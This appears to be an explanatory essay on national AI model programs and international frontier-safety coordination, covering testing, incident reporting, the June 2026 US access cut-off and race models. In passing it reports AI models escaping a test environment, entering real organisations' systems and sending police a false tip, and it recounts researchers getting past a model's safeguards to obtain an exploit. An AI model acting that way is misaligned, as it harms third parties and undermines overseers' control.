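# National AI model programs and the difficulty of frontier safety coordination

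## What does coordination on frontier AI safety require?

In coordination on frontier AI safety, governments and AI companies in different countries try to work together to manage the risks of the most capable AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at the time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models, but people everywhere use them, so a mistake in one company's training or testing can cause harm in other countries. Other governments have started national model programs, in which they fund or back a domestic developer to train large AI models. Whether these programs make coordination harder depends on which kinds of coordination, difficulty and additional actor one means.

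### Models, tests and incidents

"General-purpose" means that one model can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry, where a narrower AI system might only read X-rays. "Frontier" is relative, so an unchanged model can be at the frontier in spring and well behind it by winter. The term has no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on capability relative to today's best models, definitions that also require a capacity for severe harm to the public, and definitions based on computing power, along with critics who regard the term as hype. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "particularly capable general-purpose AI", which is loose but good enough for most purposes.

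Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, but Bengio and colleagues note that a growing share of the gains comes from refinements after the initial training, so compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do.

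An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how safely it behaves, and comparing two results requires knowing how each test was run. In July 2026, for instance, British and American government testers had Kimi K3 try to break through a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the whole task once in ten attempts and got to step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capability, so the figures do not describe what a paying customer would get.

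An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, and a near miss is one in which it almost does. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts four kinds of harm in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. It uses "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms, a category that includes near misses and much else.

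A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models or develops methods for testing them, whatever its official name. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Bodies from nine countries and the EU work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members, which do not include China.

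### Three tasks

People mostly want international AI safety to provide model testing that others accept, agreement on which models the rules cover, and shared reports when something goes wrong.

The developer has the model, so it has to test it before release and let outsiders test it too. A national authority, usually a safety institute backed by a regulator, has to run its own tests and decide what to do about a bad result. An international body has to make testing methods similar enough that officials in one country can rely on results from another. Otherwise, two competent teams can reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and the developer can cite whichever one suits it. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), results for the same model can differ when testers use different risk categories, benchmarks and red-team tasks (deliberate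 attempts to make a model misbehave).

Testing can also fail when everyone agrees on the method, because nobody has the power to act on the results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws and guidance of twenty middle powers, meaning countries (and the EU) that carry weight in AI markets or rules but host no frontier developer. Almost every evaluation body it identifies lacks the authority to act on its own findings. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

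Deciding which models the rules cover falls mainly to legislators. In the EU and California, they have chosen to impose legal duties on models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, while California defines a "frontier model" as one above 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore exceeds the EU threshold but not the Californian one. Developers have to count their operations and report them honestly, regulators have to check the count, and an international body would have to keep national thresholds from diverging. If these steps fail, a dangerous model could escape the rules everywhere, or be covered in Paris but not in San Francisco. The World Internet Conference's definition uses capability instead of a fixed threshold, which avoids an arbitrary number but leaves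 open who decides whether a model qualifies.

Even if countries agree on a common line, companies might not behave the same way in each of them. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a company can sell an identical model everywhere but write the full safety documentation only for its European customers, since the model, which is the expensive part, is already finished. They also cite the opposing view that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that building a separate model for each market would cost too much. If the opposing view is right, one strict regulator can raise standards for everybody; otherwise, each country gets only the protection it writes into its own law.

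Incident reporting between countries also starts with the developer, who usually knows first and may have reasons to keep quiet. The developer has to tell the people affected and a national authority, which then has to inform its counterparts abroad. An international body has to maintain a channel for these reports, with agreed terms and deadlines. Older fields have such arrangements. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses the convention under which states urgently notify each other of a nuclear accident as a model. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to the International Health Regulations, which require countries to escalate warning signs within set times.

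News of this kind can be useful within days. In July 2026, the American developer OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Its competitor Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases of its models getting into real organisations' systems, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

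On 7 October 2026, Anthropic told Philadelphia police that one of its models had sent them a false tip about a homicide, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police had gone months without hearing of it. This delay occurred even though the company and the police were in the same country. Countries share little incident information with each other because governments that hear of few incidents at home have little to pass on. The World Internet Conference found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in only six of the 24 countries it assessed.

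### What "harder" can mean

Coordination can get harder because it becomes harder to reach an agreement, to check that the parties keep it, to enforce it against those who don't, or to act before the harm arrives. A change that makes one of these harder may not affect the others. For example, governments can quite easily agree on a declaration that contains no commitments anyone could check. They can also agree on precise terms but fail to act when they see a party break them.

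Agreement is difficult when parties start from different assumptions about the danger. Mengesha calls the result gridlock and suggests that parties who cannot agree on how likely a disaster is might still tell one another how they would respond to one.

Verifying compliance is difficult because companies know far more about their models than outsiders do. The World Internet Conference proposes three levels of verification: reviewing a company's commitments and records, testing how the model behaves, and running technical checks that extend to the hardware. The deeper levels give stronger assurance but require the inspected party to grant more access.

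Enforcement has to deal with free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint or effort without contributing. A developer that slows down to be careful bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the added safety, including a competitor that did not slow down. The competitor has little reason to change unless a breach carries a penalty.

Coordination also has to happen in time. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which models improve quickly but evidence about their risks comes slowly, so officials may lock in useless rules if they act early or miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait. An agreement that takes six years to negotiate could be sound, verifiable and enforceable but apply to models that nobody uses any more.

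A single government can sometimes act quickly and enforce its decision without any agreement. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for everyone late that day, as Fortune (2026) reported. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the department had published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. It ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). The order was successfully enforced within hours, but it hardly counts as coordination because it involved no agreement.

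Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, are pessimistic about most of these. As Schwab and colleagues summarise their argument, private firms hold the data on what models can do, rivalry between states rules out binding commitments, and international institutions lack enforcement power. The researchers expect meaningful global coordination to become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, which would be too late to prevent that crisis. All three obstacles would remain even if the United States and China were the only countries involved.

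Adding a country can both hinder and help coordination. Another government in a negotiation can object to the text, but if it has a competent safety institute, it can also examine a model and notice a problem that the others missed.

### Who counts as another actor

"More actors" is also ambiguous. It can mean more developers able to build dangerous models, more governments with a domestic developer to protect, or more governments with a say in the rules. The number of developers matters if the worry is a careless race or an accident, since any of them could cause one. The number of governments with a domestic developer matters if the worry is that ministers will go easy on a local company or fight abroad for rules that suit it. Bargaining gets more complicated as more governments have a say, even if none of them has trained a model.

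France shows how these numbers can move apart. When Mistral AI, a French company, began releasing models, the French government had a domestic developer to protect. But Schwab and colleagues, going by outside estimates of training compute, place Mistral below California's 10^26 line and so do not treat France as the host of a frontier developer. France also had its say already, through the G7 and the EU. The number of governments with a developer to protect went up by one, and the other two numbers stayed where they were. (The compute line is only a rough proxy for danger, and a model below it could still do serious harm.)

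Countries that take part in international AI negotiations have different degrees of influence. Cameroon and Ghana joined the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence as observers in 2025, after the negotiators had adopted their AI treaty and opened it for signature. Counting seats would give these two countries the same weight as the governments that wrote the text.

### Compared with what?

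Without national programs, the countries that now fund them would still use AI, by paying for access to American models or downloading Chinese ones. The programs should be compared with that alternative, in which the same countries have the same regulators and the same seats in international bodies but depend on models from the United States or China. Woodward and Rogoyski call them dependent states, unlike the two producer states, which control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

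Much of what makes coordination difficult would exist with or without national AI programs. The American and Chinese governments would still be rivals, their companies would still compete, and any difficulty foreign officials have in checking what a laboratory in California is doing would remain. National programs are responsible only for what they change, whether that makes coordination harder or easier. Almost by definition, they add governments with a developer to protect, but they add developers able to build dangerous models only if the programs get close enough to the frontier.

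Dependence on foreign models can cause conflict even if it leaves frontier decisions to two governments. During the June 2026 order, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and the French president said publicly that European governments could not build on models that might be cut off overnight. A dependent government can hedge by downloading open-weight models from China, which nobody can switch off remotely if it runs them on its own machines. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could restrict the next generation. Dependence also gives a government little influence over safety. Schwab and colleagues write that it must govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

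Dependence may not last, either. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility alone was enough for Europe to build Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, and for Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou. Together these systems cost tens of billions of dollars. The parallel is not exact, because frontier models cost more to keep up with than satellites do, but it suggests that dependent states tend to start national programs of their own. Any advantages dependence has for safety coordination could therefore be temporary.

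## Which countries fund their own models, and how capable are those models?

South Korea, Japan, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, France, Canada and Switzerland have all put public money or public computers behind domestic AI models, and the EU plans to do the same. None has produced a frontier model, though some have come much closer than others. Their governments also have different goals, from a chatbot that speaks good Hindi to a system that would keep running if the US government cut off access to American models.

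### South Korea's contest

South Korea runs its program as a knockout competition. In 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT picked five teams to build models that could rival the leading American and Chinese ones (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI, and then admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies. In August it compared the four teams and dropped Motif. It will choose two winners in early 2027 (박, 2026, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*).

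Naver's entry failed because the ministry ruled that it was not independent enough to count as a domestic model. The ministry wanted models trained from scratch, which means that the developer starts with random parameters and sets all of them through its own training. Naver had used a ready-made component for reading images from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

The state supports its teams with chips, providing around 768 Nvidia B200 processors in the first half of 2026 and promising about 1,000 for the second half. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) reports that a ministry official put the cost at 40 billion won per team for six months, or 120 billion won (less than $100 million) for all three. The price suggests that each team gets about 1,000 chips, because if the three teams shared 1,000, six months' rent would exceed what such chips have usually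 cost to buy.

Motif scored highest of the four teams on benchmarks, with 24.6 points out of 40, but lost because it came last in both expert reviews, worth 35 points, and user ratings, worth 25. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) gives the totals out of 100 as 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG AI Research and 65.8 for Motif. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said that Motif's technology was outstanding but that its model was less usable than the others.

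The ministry would have kept Motif if it had cared only about reaching the frontier, but it also wanted models that Korean firms and citizens would use. It praised Upstage, for example, for putting its model into the Daum web portal and working with a Korean chip designer. But Lee also reports that the ministry is reviewing a separate plan to support "frontier-level" models, which could reshape or replace the contest.

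### The other programs

France and Canada back private companies that were already selling their own models, Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto. Both have private investors, and public money covers a small part of their spending. India picked a start-up, Sarvam AI, and gave it access to government-subsidised chips. In Switzerland, two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained a model called Apertus on the national supercomputer and published their methods along with the parameters.

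Several programs started with another developer's open-weight model and trained it further. This saves most of the cost, but it leaves the program dependent on the original developer's next release and gives local engineers less practice at the harder work of training a model from scratch. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN built its Arabic models on Llama 2, from the American company Meta, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce. In the UAE, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon models from scratch, while K2 Think, which a state-funded university and the company G42 released in 2025, started from Qwen.

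A shortcut can be a stage on the way to something else. One of Sarvam's models from 2025 was a version of Mistral Small with extra training in Indian languages, but by February 2026 the company had trained a much larger model from scratch. (Building on an existing model also makes it harder to say how much compute went into the result, which matters for rules based on training compute.)

Japan, Germany and the EU have announced more than they have delivered. *Against Comparative Advantage* lists SoftBank, Sony and Honda as backers of Japan's National Foundation Model Initiative and mentions a German plan for an open-source model. Germany's best-known developer, Aleph Alpha, is no longer independent because Cohere bought it earlier in 2026.

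| Program | Public support | Models | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About 1,000 B200 chips per team for six months, worth some 40 billion won (2026) | A.X K2, Solar Open2, K-EXAONE 2.0; Motif 3 until August | From scratch |
| Japan | About 1 trillion yen planned over five years | National Foundation Model Initiative | New model planned |
| India | Use of 4,096 H100 chips for Sarvam AI (2025) | Sarvam 105B (2026) | From scratch; an earlier model used Mistral Small |
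| UAE | State-funded institute and university | Falcon; K2 Think (2025) | Falcon from scratch; K2 Think from Qwen |
| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN belongs to the sovereign wealth fund | Arabic-language models | Llama 2 |
| France | The state investment bank joined Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round (2025) | Mistral Large 3 (2025) | From scratch |
| Canada | Up to C$240 million for Cohere (2024) | Command A (2025) | From scratch |
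| Switzerland | Public universities and the national supercomputer | Apertus, 70 billion parameters (2025) | From scratch |
| EU | €20 billion planned for large data centres; €37.4 million for the OpenEuroLLM project (2025) | OpenEuroLLM | From scratch |

These sums are hard to compare because some are grants, some are estimates of what the chips would rent for, and the largest are announcements that depend on later budgets. The EU's €20 billion is for data centres, not models, and Mistral's €1.7 billion came mostly from private investors. However they are counted, all these sums are small compared with what American companies spend.

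### How far behind are they?

Korea offers the most direct comparison, because its ministry used an outside index in its scoring. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from around the world, gave Motif 3 a score of 47 in August 2026, while a leading American model scored 63. Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) reports that Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 42, SK Telecom's A.X K2 35, and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 31. Motif and Upstage had the two highest scores of any developer outside the United States and China.

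Artificial Analysis called South Korea a solid third in the world, and Korean officials repeated the claim. That ranking reflects how many decent models the country has, as Money Today points out, but no Korean model comes close to the best American ones.

The models did not rank by size. Motif 3, with 314 billion parameters, beat the SK Telecom and LG models, which are more than twice as large. LG still thinks it has to build large models. Its research co-head, Lim Woo-hyung, said that small models alone would not close the gap with the global technology companies, and that gains were slower this round because LG was learning to train at scale (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). Lim had a disappointing score to explain, so this is partly an excuse, but every frontier developer believes roughly the same thing.

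Index scores need some caution. During the Korean contest, a dispute arose over whether entrants had tuned their models to the tests, which would inflate their scores. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and it found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Artificial Analysis has also revised the index since August. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *AI 트렌드*, combines nine tests, and its scores cannot be compared with older ones.

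Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long followers take to match the leader. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, a gap similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

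The French developer Mistral was less than five months behind the frontier at its closest, in July 2024, but nearly 18 months behind by February 2026. That puts it roughly a year behind the best Chinese models, which are free to download.

These averages probably make the trailing models look more capable than they are. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Yet in the government test on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got little more than half as far as the leading American models. A model can be close to the leaders on published benchmarks and still be well behind on a long task with real obstacles. Safety officials care most about long tasks, and Motif's score of 47 is weak evidence of how well it would do on them.

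A third measure is training compute. As of 30 July 2026, no developer in the twenty middle powers that Schwab and colleagues reviewed had reached California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Canada and France are boundary cases because Cohere and Mistral train general-purpose models but fall below the threshold. These estimates come from outside the companies and can be off by a fair amount.

Nothing in Korea's August round suggests that this has changed. A B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Suppose that a team ran 1,000 of them without a break for six months, at 40 per cent of that speed, which would be respectable:

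1,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about a seventh of California's 10^26 threshold, even if the team uses all the compute for one training run and none for experiments. SK Telecom and LG can add their own chips, but the government's contribution alone would not take any of the teams past the threshold.

### Why governments pay for models that are behind

Governments give four main reasons for funding models: language, industry, defence and the fear of losing access. These require quite different levels of capability.

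Serving local languages is the least demanding goal for a national model. A model for Indian courts or Swiss cantonal offices has to be good at Hindi or Swiss German, which a developer can achieve well below the frontier. Industrial policy requires a more capable model, because firms will not use a domestic model for long if their competitors have a much better one. Schwab and colleagues note that much AI policy in middle powers aims to secure a fair share of the benefits, through chips, skills, local languages and support for domestic industry, and that many governments find this more pressing than the risks.

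Defence is harder still, because how capable a country's model needs to be depends on the opponent's model. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about middle powers, expects attackers to have systems close to the frontier, whether by stealing them, jailbreaking them (tricking them into ignoring their safeguards) or downloading open-weight models. A country that defends its networks with a model a year and a half old would be at a real disadvantage.

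The fear of losing access has grown the most. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* describes three risks of increasing severity. A foreign supplier can raise its prices, as software companies do. It can restrict supply, much as oil exporters do, because computing power is scarce and the supplier has better uses for it. Or the supplier's government can order it to stop serving a country. Buying from several suppliers deals with price increases and helps with shortages, but it does little about a government cutoff if all the good suppliers are American.

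Access to AI models became a diplomatic favour before anyone lost it. *Against Comparative Advantage* cites reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get access to Anthropic's Mythos. If the US government can grant access this way, it can also withhold it.

Countries can also seek more control over AI without building their own models. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses "sovereign AI" to mean a strategy for gaining that control, which can include specialising in one part of the supply chain or aligning with a superpower. The UAE, which is investing heavily in American AI and hosting a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi, has gone far in aligning with the United States. According to Chatham House, alignment offers speed and stability because the junior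 partner gets the best technology without having to develop it. The junior partner also has few options if the superpower changes its mind.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Shortly before the release, Anthropic had said it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

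The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so Americans lost access to both models as well. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available everywhere. Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

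The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same problems to other models, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7.

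Anthropic was defending its product, and the government never published a case that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's account. But if that account is right, the order denied foreigners something they could get from a Chinese company the same day.

The government relaxed its position in steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. The same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, put the number of partners at about 20. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

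Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, the day after the order ended. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because the company was still discussing their access with the government. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026).

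Allied governments had no part in this. Although UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, British users lost the model along with everyone else. Anthropic later promised earlier access for testers and quicker warnings about jailbreaks, but it made those promises to the US government. Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026), written just after the order, describes the allies as collateral damage. It argues that officials were worried about domestic cybersecurity, that export controls were the strongest tool at hand, and that nobody seriously considered the effects abroad.

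If Leicht is right, the episode is more worrying than a deliberate threat would have been, because a government can respond to a threat by negotiating or making concessions, but can't do much about a decision made without considering that government.

The June cut-off was a weaker argument for national models than it looked. A French hospital that lost Fable 5 on Friday night could have used Opus 4.8 on Saturday morning, and Opus was almost certainly better than anything from Mistral. A national model would help only if a cut-off also covered older American models and the country did not want to use Chinese ones. Nobody can rule out such a cut-off any more, which may be enough to keep countries funding their own models.

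### When would a national program reach the frontier?

Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026), researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reduce the question to two variables in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. The first is how fast the frontier is moving. The second is what they call the "frontier premium", or how big a gap separates the top systems from cheaper options such as open-source models. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four possible worlds, which they call Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

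Chokepoint World is the scenario with fast progress and a large gap. Huge amounts of compute produce dramatic gains, and the leading companies keep their methods secret and learn to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The United States keeps its lead in chips, so even China falls further behind. Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict the best models, and Winter-Levy and colleagues see June 2026 as an early sign of this.

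Governments in that world would have the most reason to want a frontier model but the least chance of building one. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that many would do better to hold something the American AI industry needs, such as a position in the chip supply chain, so that cutting them off would hurt that industry.

National programs have an easier time when the gap between cheap models and the best ones is small, because a Korean or Indian team can use the same techniques that keep cheap models close. If progress is also slow, the team has time to apply them. Several more countries could then have something close to a frontier developer without spending as much as American developers do. But a government would hardly need its own model, because a free one would be nearly as good. Dangerous capabilities would spread with or without national programs, since anyone could download a model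 that has them.

Even with a small gap, national developers would have to improve quickly to avoid falling further behind, because progress is fast. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 held the top position for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has since led for more than a little over three months. Korea's contest began in 2025 and will have its winners in early 2027, by which time the leading model will have changed several times.

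Progress is currently fast, and the leaders' advantage is about four months on Epoch AI's index but wider on difficult cyber tasks. The speed of progress and the size of that advantage are connected, as Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge, because progress that depends on enormous compute also tends to widen the gap.

Leicht thinks most middle powers cannot reach the frontier. A developer needs capital, energy, chips, talent and enough revenue to pay for the next round of development. The most ambitious projects outside the United States promise to match the computing capacity it had a year earlier, and American companies will have advanced further by the time those projects finish. Leicht also doubts that a new method will get around these limits. Looking for new methods takes compute too, and the big companies have found several without losing their lead.

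Leicht worries about national champions that build good models but stay behind the frontier. If a program collapses, the government has to change course, but a program that always seems about to catch up can use up money and attention for years. Ministers who have staked their reputations on it are also tempted to push hospitals and companies into using its products. Leicht proposes that governments give such developers limited support, keep a company like Mistral as a shared fallback for European allies, and buy frontier AI from the United States under long-term agreements. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) likewise argues that middle powers should compete at putting frontier AI to use in their economies and governments.

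After the cut-off, Leicht estimated in *The Moonshot* that a serious attempt would cost $500 billion over four years, including $275–300 billion for about 3 million chips of the B200's generation and the data centres to hold them. These would need five to six gigawatts of power, the output of several nuclear reactors. Leicht says the numbers may be off by a lot but should be of the right order of magnitude. Korea's three remaining teams have about 3,000 chips from the state between them, a thousandth of the number in Leicht's estimate.

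Leicht offers the plan as a blueprint for believers and as proof for sceptics that it will never happen. For both groups, it shows how far the existing programs are from being frontier projects, despite the claims in their press releases.

*Against Comparative Advantage* makes the best case for building a national model even if it falls short of the frontier. It proposes keeping American frontier models as the first choice, with a domestic model as a backup that nobody abroad can switch off. The backup would improve a country's bargaining position, because an American supplier cannot charge as much for something the customer can partly replace. Local companies and the security services could also build specialised systems on it. Its author was not an obvious supporter of the idea, having earlier helped to decide that a "BritGPT" would waste public money.

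The essay's main example is the South Korean steelmaker POSCO. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that South Korea should not make steel, because it had no iron ore, few skilled workers and a small home market next door to the world's most efficient producer. The government went ahead, and by 1981 the bank was calling POSCO the most efficient steelmaker in the world. On this view, a country can create a comparative advantage by investing in it.

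Catching up in steel was easier than catching up in AI. POSCO had more than a decade, and a tonne of steel that was competitive in 1975 was still worth buying in 1980, whereas an AI model is out of date within a year. Even the essay's modest goal of a backup is demanding, because a backup worth having should beat the open-weight models a country could download. One of these, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost four times as many as Korea's largest entry. The essay's case is strongest for governments that will not trust Chinese models in sensitive work, because their alternative is a weaker model or none.

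If a group of countries paid for a serious attempt at a frontier model, they would create a single developer. Leicht does not think any one country could afford the project or resist American pressure alone. Leicht names the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely founders, and considers Britain, Japan and South Korea probably too close to Washington to join reliably. The project would buy up roughly half of the existing sector, including teams from Mistral and Cohere, so it would add a frontier developer but reduce the number of smaller ones. It would also give dozens of governments a stake in its success.

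## Does adding developers to a race make each of them less careful?

A developer that is losing a race can save time by testing less. If extra rivals make that more tempting, a new national program could make every other developer more dangerous, even if its own AI model is harmless. Economists and political scientists have modelled such races for more than a decade, usually assuming two identical players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes that assumption as standard. Only a few models let the number of players vary, and their results differ on whether adding players makes the outcome worse.

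### A race that rewards skipping precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

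A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range up to µ, which determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. Giving up all safety adds 1 to a team's score, which rarely changes the winner if µ is 10 but often does if µ is 2.

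Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own level of safety while the others keep theirs. They begin with teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Teams with the same information choose the same level of safety, so each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

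Now suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so it gains εes/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. This costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The winner is as careful as everyone else, so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) when µ is below en. When µ is en or more, teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 0% with two teams, 60% with five and 80% with ten.

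Adding teams does make each team less careful. The gain from cutting a corner is the same whether a team has one rival or nine, but the expected harm falls as rivals are added, because a team that expects to win one race in ten also expects its own precautions to matter only one time in ten.

Each extra team adds less risk than the one before. A third team raises the risk from 0% to 33%, while an eleventh raises it from 80% to 82%. Several American and Chinese companies are already racing, so if this model is right, most of the risk that comes from adding teams is already present.

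Enmity and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product. Ten teams with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as five teams with an enmity of 1, so halving the enmity makes up for doubling the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) analyses one way to reduce enmity, which is for developers to promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. If all teams pledge half of the prize to causes they value as much as their own success, the effective enmity halves. With five teams and µ = 2, that would cut the risk from 60% to 20%.

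### What the teams know about each other

Developers know a fair amount about each other because anyone can test a released model. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader only has to worry about the team in second place. Suppose the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning would then be worth roughly s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better for the second team only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is larger than e.

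If e = 1, the leader has a capability of 1.8 and the second team has 1.2, the gap is 0.6, so the leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk is 40%. Adding one team at 0.5, or twenty of them, changes nothing. Adding a team at 1.7 shrinks the gap to 0.1 and raises the risk to 90%.

Averaged over all possible team capabilities, the risk when e = 1 and µ = 2 is about 42% with two teams and 67% with five. It rises because the model makes newcomers as likely to be highly capable as the other teams, so adding teams narrows the average gap between the best two. This gap is µ/(n + 1), or 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

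Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability x then chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so only teams with capability below en − e + 1 take risks. If µ is below that threshold, every team takes some risk, and the risk of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), which rises with n. If µ is above it, the risk is (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n), which can fall as teams join because a weak team is less likely to beat a larger field.

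| What teams know | Number of teams | Risk if e = 1, µ = 2 | Risk if e = 0.5, µ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
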